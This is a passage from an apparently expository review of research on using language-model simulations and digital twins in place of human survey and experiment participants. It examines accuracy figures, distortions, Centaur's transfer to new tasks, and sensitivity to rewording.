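Perfect alignment would answer Crockett and Messeri's concern about unrepresentative samples, since the model would represent everyone's concepts. It would not remove the streetlight effect, and might strengthen it by making simulation more tempting. Ratings of blame would be easier to interpret, because researchers could assume that "blame" meant the same thing in the model's ratings as in people's. Alignment would help less with ratings of gratitude if the model had the concept but no feeling to report.

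If an agent used every concept as people do, Zeng and colleagues' objection would get stronger, because the agent would be even harder to reduce to a simple explanation. The argument about power would not change. A perfect forecast of how every citizen will vote would not be a reason to cancel the election, because voting gives citizens a say as well as revealing what they want.

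## How closely simulated answers match human answers

Some objections to replacing participants would hold even if simulated answers matched human answers perfectly, but most weaken as the match improves. How closely they match today depends on what researchers compare. A model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people without predicting how many people each will persuade, and it can get a national average right while getting most individuals wrong. The benchmark also matters, because people sometimes change their answers when asked again, and a guess at the most common answer is often right.

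### The effects of experiments

The most encouraging large result comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects in 70 survey experiments on American samples. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), by Anthis and colleagues, reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorized results are unlikely to explain it. But the correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey, and for differences in an effect between demographic groups. Models also estimated effects poorly in the Swedish and Ghanaian vaccination trials, which were field experiments.

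A correlation shows whether a model puts effects in the right order, but not whether it gets their sizes right. Predicted effects of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, even though every prediction is double the real effect. Language models often overestimate effects. Cui, Li and Zhou used them to repeat 156 scenario-based studies from psychology and management, and Peng and colleagues cite the project as evidence of this overestimation.

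Part of the inflation comes from simulated answers that vary too little. Psychologists usually express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. In the gratitude study, dividing each difference by the standard deviation in the gratitude group gives

- people: 0.81 / 1.33 = 0.61
- twins: 1.33 / 0.71 = 1.87

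The twins' raw effect was about 1.6 times too large. Their standardised effect was 3 times too large, because standardising divides the difference by the spread of the answers, and the twins' spread was too small.

This makes simulations a poor guide to how many people a study needs. Suppose a psychologist wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gratitude effect and assumes that answers vary equally in both groups. She would need about 6 people per group according to the simulated figures, but about 44 according to the human figures. With only 6, the study would usually miss the effect.

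Low variation also makes it easy to get a statistically significant result, meaning a difference larger than chance alone would readily produce. The test compares the difference with the variation among simulated answers, and the researcher can generate as many answers as the budget allows, so even a slight quirk in how a model responds to two versions of a prompt can be significant. The rate of up to 83 percent mentioned earlier for such false positives comes from the project by Cui and colleagues.

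Suppose researchers use a simulation to screen 100 ideas, 30 of which would work in people. If the simulation gave significant results for all 30 and for 83 percent of the others, 88 ideas would pass. Only 34 percent of those would work, compared with 30 percent of ideas picked at random. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, since human studies sometimes miss real effects. Researchers can also do better by ranking ideas by simulated effect size and ignoring significance, which is closer to what Hewitt's team tested.

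Researchers who have no human results for an experiment sometimes check whether the simulated answers look realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realism was a weak guide to how accurately the same simulations estimated treatment effects. As in the Swedish vaccination trial, a simulation can come close to each group's average and still misjudge the difference between the groups.

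### Individual people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the interview study behind some of the best-known claims for digital twins. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI voice interviewer asked each of them about their life and views for about two hours. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also filled out a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money and completed five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

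The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. The researchers gave it different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They withheld the answers being predicted and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview. In the table, the third column divides each accuracy by 79.5 percent, the share of their own answers that participants repeated. The last column rescales accuracy so that always choosing the most common answer scores 0 percent and predicting people's answers as well as they repeat them scores 100 percent.

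| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to self-agreement | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below 0 |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
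| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first version of the study became known for the twins' score of 85 percent. Peng and colleagues explain that this score is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 79.5 percent of their answers, a score of 85 percent means that the twins got about 68 percent of answers right. The score is also less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the most common answer for every person scores 75 percent on the same measure.

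Dividing a model's accuracy by people's self-agreement is still reasonable, because nobody can expect a model to predict answers given on a whim, and a raw accuracy of 68 percent doesn't show how close the model comes to people's own consistency. But self-agreement is lower than the true noise ceiling. Suppose that everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it 90 percent of the time. Their answers on two occasions will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time. Its relative score would be 110 percent, so a twin that scores 100 percent may still have room to improve.

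The table also shows that predictions from demographic facts were barely better than guessing the most common answer. Most silicon samples rely on such facts, so their individual respondents should not be taken to represent particular people. The interview clearly improved predictions, and a set of survey answers helped about as much (69.3 percent).

Statistical methods can match these results if researchers already have other people's answers to the question. Decision trees trained on those answers, using each person's demographics and other survey responses, reached 72.6 percent. Claude reached 72.8 percent without training on anyone's answers to the question. The highest score, 75.2 percent, came from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, on other participants' answers along with their interviews and surveys. The same fine-tuning with only demographic facts in place of the interviews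 and surveys reached 62.2 percent.

Knowing more about people did not help in the economic games, where the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 when people played again two weeks later. The twins played more rationally than the participants did, and the extra information did not reliably change that. It did reduce other distortions. For instance, it closed 57 percent of the gap between the simulated and human spread of answers, and 46 percent of the gap in the size of experimental effects (with a plausible range of 27 to 73 percent). Park and colleagues registered their core measures of accuracy in advance, but not the measures of distortion or the tests that used survey answers.

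### New studies on the same twins

Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind the gratitude study's twins, covers more than 2,000 people and at first produced similar figures. The Twin-2K-500 paper reported that twins were 72 percent accurate on questions they had not seen, which is 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. The paper did not compare the twins with simpler methods, and many of the questions came from well-known studies that may have been in the model's training text.

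Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

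| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of answers about each person instead of 14 demographic facts improved the correlation but did not make them significantly more accurate. The difference in accuracy was only 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. For example, suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model might predict 3 for both from demographic facts alone, and 3 and 5 from full records. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the full records let the model predict which person feels less in control.

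The twins' averages were not very useful either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and the researchers calculate that asking about 10 people would give a similarly accurate estimate.

A correlation of 0.20 is far below the correlations Park's team reported, such as 0.86 for personality. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams correlated. In their first version, Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with the twin's across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I am considerate" than with "I am often rude", so even a generic respondent scores well. Correlating across people removes this advantage and is the better measure for predicting which voters will support a candidate or which customers will buy a product.

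The outcomes were also hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the records that the twins used and up to 650 people's answers to each new question. Its predictions correlated with people's actual answers at less than 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did with about 180 people's answers, even though they had none to learn from. But much of what people answered did not seem to depend on anything in the records, so a better language model would have limited room to improve on the twins' correlation of 0.20.

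The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone's account of their life and politics helps predict their attitudes to religion or government, which the General Social Survey measures. It helps less in predicting how they will divide money with a stranger or react to a particular article. Researchers who cite the 85 or 92 percent figure for twins in general assume that their own questions resemble the survey's.

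### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways their twins distort human behaviour. First, the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no information about anyone (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

The second is stereotyping. The twins were closer still to versions built from demographic facts alone (0.132), which the researchers take as a sign that the model relied on demographics and made little use of the rest of the record. But the conventional statistical model was also only slightly more accurate with the full records than with demographics alone, so this may be partly because the rest contained little that would have helped.

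Accuracy was also higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits. The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins were more likely than human participants to think that others can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more accepting of companies that use algorithms to hire staff. A technology company that surveyed twins about its products could therefore get a flattering result.

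Finally, the twins' answers were more accurate and more rational than those of the people they simulated. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even though their prompts included each person's results on cognitive tests. Aher and colleagues found similar hyper-accuracy in questions about melting points. The twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior third option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles.

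Distortions like these make twins harder to predict than people. The researchers asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to forecast five of the experiments. The average effect in people fell within the experts' 95 percent confidence interval in all five, but the effect in twins fell outside it in three. At least for these experiments, expert forecasts were a reasonable alternative to simulation.

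### Public opinion

A poll estimates what share of the public holds an opinion, so errors about individuals do no harm if they cancel out. They did not cancel out when the Pew Research Center compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of people. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some opinions as almost universal. Pew was already wary of synthetic respondents, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had the human polls needed for the test.

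A model can exaggerate differences between groups and give near-unanimous answers even when it predicts individuals as well as possible. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, and that a model is given only each person's party. It will be right most often, for 60 percent of people, if it predicts that every Democrat supports the policy and every Republican opposes it. But the simulated poll will then show unanimous parties 100 points apart, when the real gap is 20.

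If the parties are the same size, the simulated national figure will be 50 percent, which is correct. A researcher who checked only that figure would conclude the simulation worked. But if 60 percent of both parties support the policy, the same rule gives 100 percent support nationally. Asking the model for probabilities instead of single answers would solve the problem in this example, if the probabilities were accurate.

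Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, found a similar contrast with ChatGPT. Its average scores were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but its answers varied less, and regressions relating its answers to people's characteristics often gave significantly different results from regressions on the human data. The results also changed significantly over three months with the same prompt, so another researcher might not have reproduced even the averages.

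Tests by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, support the same conclusions. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* notes that the company's first simulations came within 4 points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and could reach 30 in the smallest.

According to Verasight, a later system of digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. The twins did well on questions that pollsters already ask all the time, which is a problem for anyone hoping to save money by using them.

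The company also increased the number of twins from 500 to 5,000, which reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. With a random sample of people, a tenfold increase would cut sampling error by about two thirds. Pollsters could expect an error of roughly 6.7 points from a random sample of a few dozen people on an evenly divided question. A margin of error based on 5,000 simulated respondents would therefore greatly understate the poll's likely error.

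Real polls have errors besides sampling error, but election results provide an independent check on both human and synthetic polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two in 14 races. On an average that gives more weight to large misses, the synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4. With only 14 races, this difference is not decisive. An error of either size could put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race.

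### Consumer research

The study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs is often cited for a figure of 90 percent. According to *synthetic respondents*, a summary of research on the subject, this is a percentage of human test-retest reliability, which is how closely a survey's results match when it is repeated. Like the 85 percent for digital twins, the figure is a ratio, and it does not mean that the simulated shoppers answered correctly 90 percent of the time.

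For example, suppose a company surveys two groups of people about the same products, and the products' average ratings correlate at 0.80 between the groups. A simulation that reached 90 percent of this reliability would correlate with the human ratings at 0.72. It would rank the products in much the same order as people do, but it could rate every product a point too high without lowering the correlation. The company therefore could not use the result to forecast how many people would say they would buy a product.

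Ranking products is easier than the task Peng and colleagues set their twins. The company's 57 surveys had about 160 respondents each, and averaging over that many people removes most individual differences. To predict the average, a model needs only information about what shoppers in general like in a toothpaste, which much public text discusses. The simulated ratings also varied too little, so they would be less useful for finding a product that a minority of customers would love.

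### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from older models. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, and neither beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.23 with the temperature set to zero. Verasight tried using newer models, combining several models, and giving them live news. None of these changes improved its twins' answers, and some made them worse.

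The best evidence about a more recent model comes from the study by Park and colleagues, which now includes Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in the original version. With the interviews alone, Claude matched people's answers 87 percent as well as people matched their own, compared with 85 percent in the first version. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed which questions they use. If it is roughly right, two years of progress in AI improved the twins less than adding each person's survey answers did, which raised the figure from 87 to 92 percent.

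More capable models can still be much better than weak ones. In the headline experiment by Hoq and Weninger, GPT-5.2 came much closer to the human bias towards politically friendly news than Gemma 2 or a small Llama model did. Given the same interviews and survey answers, Claude was 72.8 percent accurate and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B was 69.0 percent accurate, but Qwen overtook Claude after fine-tuning. General ability seems to help up to a point, after which a model gains more from information about the people it represents and from training on people's actual answers.

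One plausible reason is that developers train models to be knowledgeable and consistent, while many human answers are neither. Another is that even a more capable model cannot recover facts about a person that are missing from its prompt. Training a leading model specifically to imitate people could still bring a large improvement, as the fine-tuned Qwen suggests on a small scale.

### Uses that this accuracy supports

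Ranking is the best-supported use of simulated answers. A charity with ten versions of an appeal could simulate all of them and test the two or three most promising on people. The correlation would probably be lower than 0.85 among those ten versions, because Hewitt's 476 effects came from experiments on many topics, with treatments of varying strength, and those are easier to tell apart than ten similar appeals. If the correlation did hold, choosing the simulated winner would on average secure 85 percent of the improvement from choosing the true winner. Even with a lower correlation, the charity would risk little, because it would base its final choice on human answers.

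Simulations are much less reliable for estimating a level, such as the share of the public that supports a policy. The simulated figure may be close on a familiar question, but a researcher cannot tell from the simulation whether it is, and a modest human survey would usually be more accurate. Claims about subgroups have the weakest support, because models exaggerate the differences between groups and make their largest errors within groups. GPT-4 predicted the overall effects of experiments well, but not how those effects differed by gender or ethnicity.

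Twins built from long interviews are accurate enough to fill some gaps in an attitude survey. If a participant skipped a question about confidence in Congress, a prediction that is right 73 percent of the time is more accurate than filling in the most common answer. But the researcher could do about as well with decision trees trained on other participants' answers. A language model has an advantage over decision trees only when nobody has answered the question yet, and then the researcher has no human answers to check its prediction against.

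## Whether the match holds for new tasks and changed wording

When researchers ask a proxy a question that nobody has asked people, they rely on its past agreement with people carrying over to the new question. Those who think matching answers is enough and those who think the model must share human concepts have different expectations about when it will carry over.

If only answers matter, a model's past agreement with people is a reason to expect agreement on similar tasks, but a weaker one as the tasks become less similar. On the concept-sharing view, agreement lasts only while the features the model relies on keep occurring together with the ones people rely on. The two views differ most over small changes. When one word of a question changes, the new question still looks very similar to the old one, so on the first view the model's record should cover both. But if that word changes the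 meaning, a model that relied on the wording will give its old answer when people change theirs.

### Centaur and its authors' claims

Much of the evidence on transfer concerns Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on this collection, called Psych-101, training it to predict only the people's choices. Fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total.

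The team scored each prediction as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A model that gave that choice 80 percent scores 0.22, and one that guesses evenly between two options scores 0.69, so lower is better. The table converts the average scores back into probabilities, so higher is better there.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model | Guessing |
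|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% | varies |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% | 33% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available | 20% if there were five options |

For the top row, the team trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It beat the models designed for particular kinds of task in all but one experiment. In the task with a new story, people made pairs of linked choices to find out which led to rewards. The story was about spaceships searching planets for treasure in the training data, and about magic carpets in the test. The team also reports good results on six other kinds of experiment missing from the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

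Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". In Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us*, Binz compares Centaur to "a virtual laboratory". *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but that the team toned this down before publication.

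The comparison with specialised models was somewhat uneven. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and test it on that person's other choices. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the prompt, while the specialised models had to use the same learning rate and amount of randomness for all participants.

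### Interpolation and extrapolation

Centaur's tests differed in how far they were from its training data. Interpolation means predicting cases that lie between those a model was trained on, and extrapolation means predicting cases beyond them. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) uses the example of an experiment on sleep loss. Suppose people score 90 on a mental test after a full night's sleep, 75 after moderate sleep loss and 40 after severe loss. A model trained on the full-sleep and severe-loss groups can predict a middling score for moderate loss just because the description of moderate loss resembles the other two. If it were trained only on full sleep and moderate loss, relying on resemblance would lead it to predict about 75 for severe loss instead of 40.

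Schlegelmilch and Dome reanalysed a study in which people rated the severity of 777 diseases. The method converts each disease's description into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, then fits a regression that predicts the ratings from those numbers. When they withheld a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.7. But when they withheld the most or least severe third, the trend in the average predictions reversed.

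They also applied a V-shaped transformation to the ratings, which gave mild and severe diseases similar values. The method still reached a correlation of 0.38 on a random third. Predicting withheld cases fairly well therefore does not show that a method has found the relationship psychologists care about.

The same problem arose with choices between slot machines. The regression correctly predicted about 72 percent of randomly withheld choices, but greatly overestimated the difference between conditions that the experiment was designed to measure.

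These tests used regressions built on small, early language models such as DistilBERT. A regression trained without high ratings may fail to extrapolate even if the underlying language model represents severity well, so the results are less informative about proxies that answer questions directly. But they show why withholding random cases is a weak test, since nearly every withheld case closely resembles others in the training data.

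Some of Centaur's new tasks also closely resembled tasks in its training data. Psych-101 includes experiments with two slot machines and others with more than three, so the new task with three falls between cases Centaur had seen. The magic carpet task changed the story but not the structure of the task. The logic questions were less like the training data, because the team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of it. Fine-tuning still helped there, but the questions were based on the American law school admission test, which offers five options. If every question here also had five, Centaur predicted people's answers slightly worse than random guessing would have.

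In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) measured the effect of distance from the training data more systematically by training 14 smaller models on Psych-101. For new participants in familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered. The eight models that could be compared most fairly each gave the person's actual choice an average probability between 58 and 60 percent. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the averages ranged from 36 to 45 percent, and larger models did clearly better.

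The figures may be lower partly because the new experiments were harder. A better comparison is with Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model not trained on Psych-101. All 14 fine-tuned models beat it on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Centaur has five times as many parameters as the largest of the 14, so it might transfer better. Oh and Gobet recommend such models for estimating how predictable people are within the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, and consider them unvalidated beyond that.

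### Does Centaur use the task?

A model could predict choices in a familiar experiment without using much of what the participants saw. For example, people often repeat their last choice, so someone's earlier choices help predict the next one. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could outperform those models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

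Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw and did. Another replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. With both changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding kept only the participants' choices, Centaur outperformed those models on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

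But their results show that Centaur used more than the choices, because it predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones. The record of a session can also reveal the task. In one task, participants decided which trees to plant, and the record listed each tree's features, the participant's decision and the resulting points, so a human reader could work out the aim without instructions.

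The order to answer J is also an ambiguous test. A simulated participant should have obeyed it, but a model trying to predict the participant's next choice was right to ignore it, because the record showed that the participant sometimes pressed other keys. Centaur's training rewarded only prediction.

Oh and Gobet, who did not work on Centaur, tested the shortcut account on 27 experiments with eight of their smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left after they removed part of the prompt:

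share kept = (guessing score − new score) / (guessing score − original score)

If guessing scores 0.69, the original prompt 0.44 and the shortened prompt 0.48, for instance, the share kept is 0.21/0.25, or 84 percent.

| What the prompt contained | Average share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The choices, with vague placeholders for what people saw and the results | −12% |
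| The choices alone, with a minimal instruction | −26% |

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. Shuffling changed the predictions more, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that earlier choices alone explain the models' success, but the models probably depended on the missing content less than the results suggest. A model that only lacked information would do about as well as guessing. These models did worse, which suggests that the strange prompts also disrupted them. Oh and Gobet did not run the test on Centaur itself. Even so, Xie and Zhu's finding holds only for some tasks, since the tasks they used to test choices alone are among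 the 27.

Even a model that does use the task to predict people's choices may need little training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) told language models other than Centaur about the structure of the task with spaceships and magic carpets, but didn't fine-tune them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

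### Running on its own choices

In most of these tests, researchers showed a model the choices a person had made so far and had it predict the next one. A model that replaces participants has no human choices to follow, so it must continue from its own earlier choices. Good prediction does not guarantee that the model will produce a realistic sequence this way. Suppose someone presses the left button 55 times, then the right button 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule started with left and then followed its own output, it would generate 100 left presses.

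Namazova and colleagues found something similar in Centaur. In one task, one option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner, a standard mathematical model of learning, better than Llama did. But when Centaur made its own choices, it adapted less clearly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The test shows a gap between prediction and behaviour, but it doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

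The team did use human data for the horizon task, another choice between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur was trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it made its own choices, it did not explore more with six left than with one.

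Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in the same task and reported that it performed about as well as people, averaging 54.1 to their 52.8, and seemed to explore to a similar degree. The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues examined overall performance and an estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices as fewer rounds remained. The pattern across rounds is a more demanding test, because a proxy can score as well as people while making different choices. But Namazova and colleagues had data from only 31 people, and the difference in measures does not fully explain why one team found human-like exploration and the other did not.

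Centaur's training data did not include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and must notice when it changes. When Centaur did the test on its own, it kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialised model predicted people's choices better and behaved more like people.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), which reprints a *Science* news story, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The team could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that the model behaves implausibly because nothing in it imposes the basic limits of human cognition.

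This is a fair objection to the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment written in words. But the digit test gave Centaur an easier task than people face. Participants hear or see digits that then disappear, whereas Centaur's digits stay in the prompt. A person with the list on paper could also copy out 256 digits. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz's team never gave people the text versions of its experiments. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of a mismatch comes from the model and how much from turning the experiment into text.

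### Small changes in wording

Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgments and people's, one of the best-known matches in the field. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether such a match holds when the wording changes slightly. They took 30 of the scenarios used in the earlier study and changed the meaning of each while keeping most of its words. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

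| Original scenario | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
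| Driving an hour out of one's way to give a friend a lift | "a second" | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur's extra training on ten million human choices made almost no difference.

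The concept-sharing view predicts this pattern. In the original scenarios, words such as "convicted prisoners" and "campaign to release" appeared alongside an injustice, so a model could match people by responding to either the words or the injustice. The rewording separated them. The lift is an exception. Its rewording made the favour trivial, but people hardly changed their rating either, so a model should respond only to changes in meaning that matter to people.

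The size of the drop does not show how a model would do on ordinary new scenarios, because the researchers wrote the changes to expose reliance on wording. People disagreed about some of the new scenarios, which were bizarre, such as closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in. For the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation of the human ratings was 2.93 on a scale only eight points wide.

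The models are also old. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models now make fewer errors with negations and opposites. Current models probably read most of these sentences correctly, but this study cannot show whether they would also rate them as people do.

### Ruling out training leakage

The reworded scenarios also prevented the models from repeating published ratings. Without such precautions, a good result on a new task may reflect training leakage. Excluding an experiment from Psych-101 does not rule out leakage, because Llama's earlier training text may have described it. Leakage is less of a problem when researchers compare Centaur with Llama, since both share that earlier training text. It matters more for the claim that Centaur can handle any experiment, because some of Centaur's apparent ability to generalize may come from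 that text.

Leakage does not explain every success, since GPT-4 also did well on the unpublished survey experiments in Hewitt's collection. But only the content of those experiments was new. They still measured how Americans answered survey questions after a treatment, a format that would have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data.

Peng and colleagues' new studies also limited leakage, but their digital twins had to predict individuals rather than differences between groups, and did poorly. A researcher checking whether a proxy transfers therefore has to use material the model has not seen and test the kind of estimate their own study needs.

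Leakage can also make a proxy worse, as it probably did when the twins showed a default effect for organ donation and their human counterparts did not. Having text about a task in the training data does not always help, though. Centaur could not perform the card-sorting test as people do, even though the test is among the most widely used in neuropsychology.

### The researcher's own choices

A failure on a new task may come from the prompt rather than the task. Models' answers sometimes change too little when the meaning changes, as in the moral scenarios, and too much when it does not. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which changing how a scenario was framed shifted models' moral judgments more than people's. They also cite work on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money. In that work, giving models human-like identities did not make their choices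 consistently human-like, and the results depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, used a game that tests how far ahead people think. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, for a total of 39. But if the other player reasons the same way, 18 is better, and so on down. Nearly all the methods the researchers tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. The reasons varied unpredictably and included the prompt's language and the role the model had to play.

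Because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, a researcher who tries many wordings can find a match by luck. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions of a prompt, each with a 5 percent chance of passing a test of agreement by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Versions of a prompt usually give related results, so the true figure would be lower, but the best of 20 would still seem to match human answers better than it does. The researcher has to test the chosen version on new human answers before trusting it.

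Jamie Cummins, who wrote the paper on analytic flexibility discussed earlier, found that no single setup was best on every measure. Setups that put people in the right order often did badly at reproducing the spread of answers or the correlations between questionnaires. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the best prompt for one measure will also work for another. If a study has no human answers to compare with, the researcher has no basis for choosing a setup.

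### Missing concepts and other explanations

When GPT-4o-mini gave the same rating to freeing wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners, it was not applying people's concept of a just punishment. It may still have had something like the concept, since it could very probably have explained how the two kinds of conviction differ if asked. Concept alignment covers how a model uses its concepts as well as how it organises them, so failing to use the concept would still count as a failure of alignment, but it would be easier to fix than a missing concept. Having the model restate what happened before rating it might get it to use a concept it already has, but could not supply a missing one.

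The errors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both responded weakly to the rewording, but on different scenarios. If both had lacked the same concept, they should have failed on the same scenarios. Errors that vary with the model and the prompt look more like unreliable reading. Failure across different tasks that require the same concept would be stronger evidence that the concept is missing. For example, a model without the concept of intent should misjudge accidents, failed attempts and insincere apologies, however the researcher words them.

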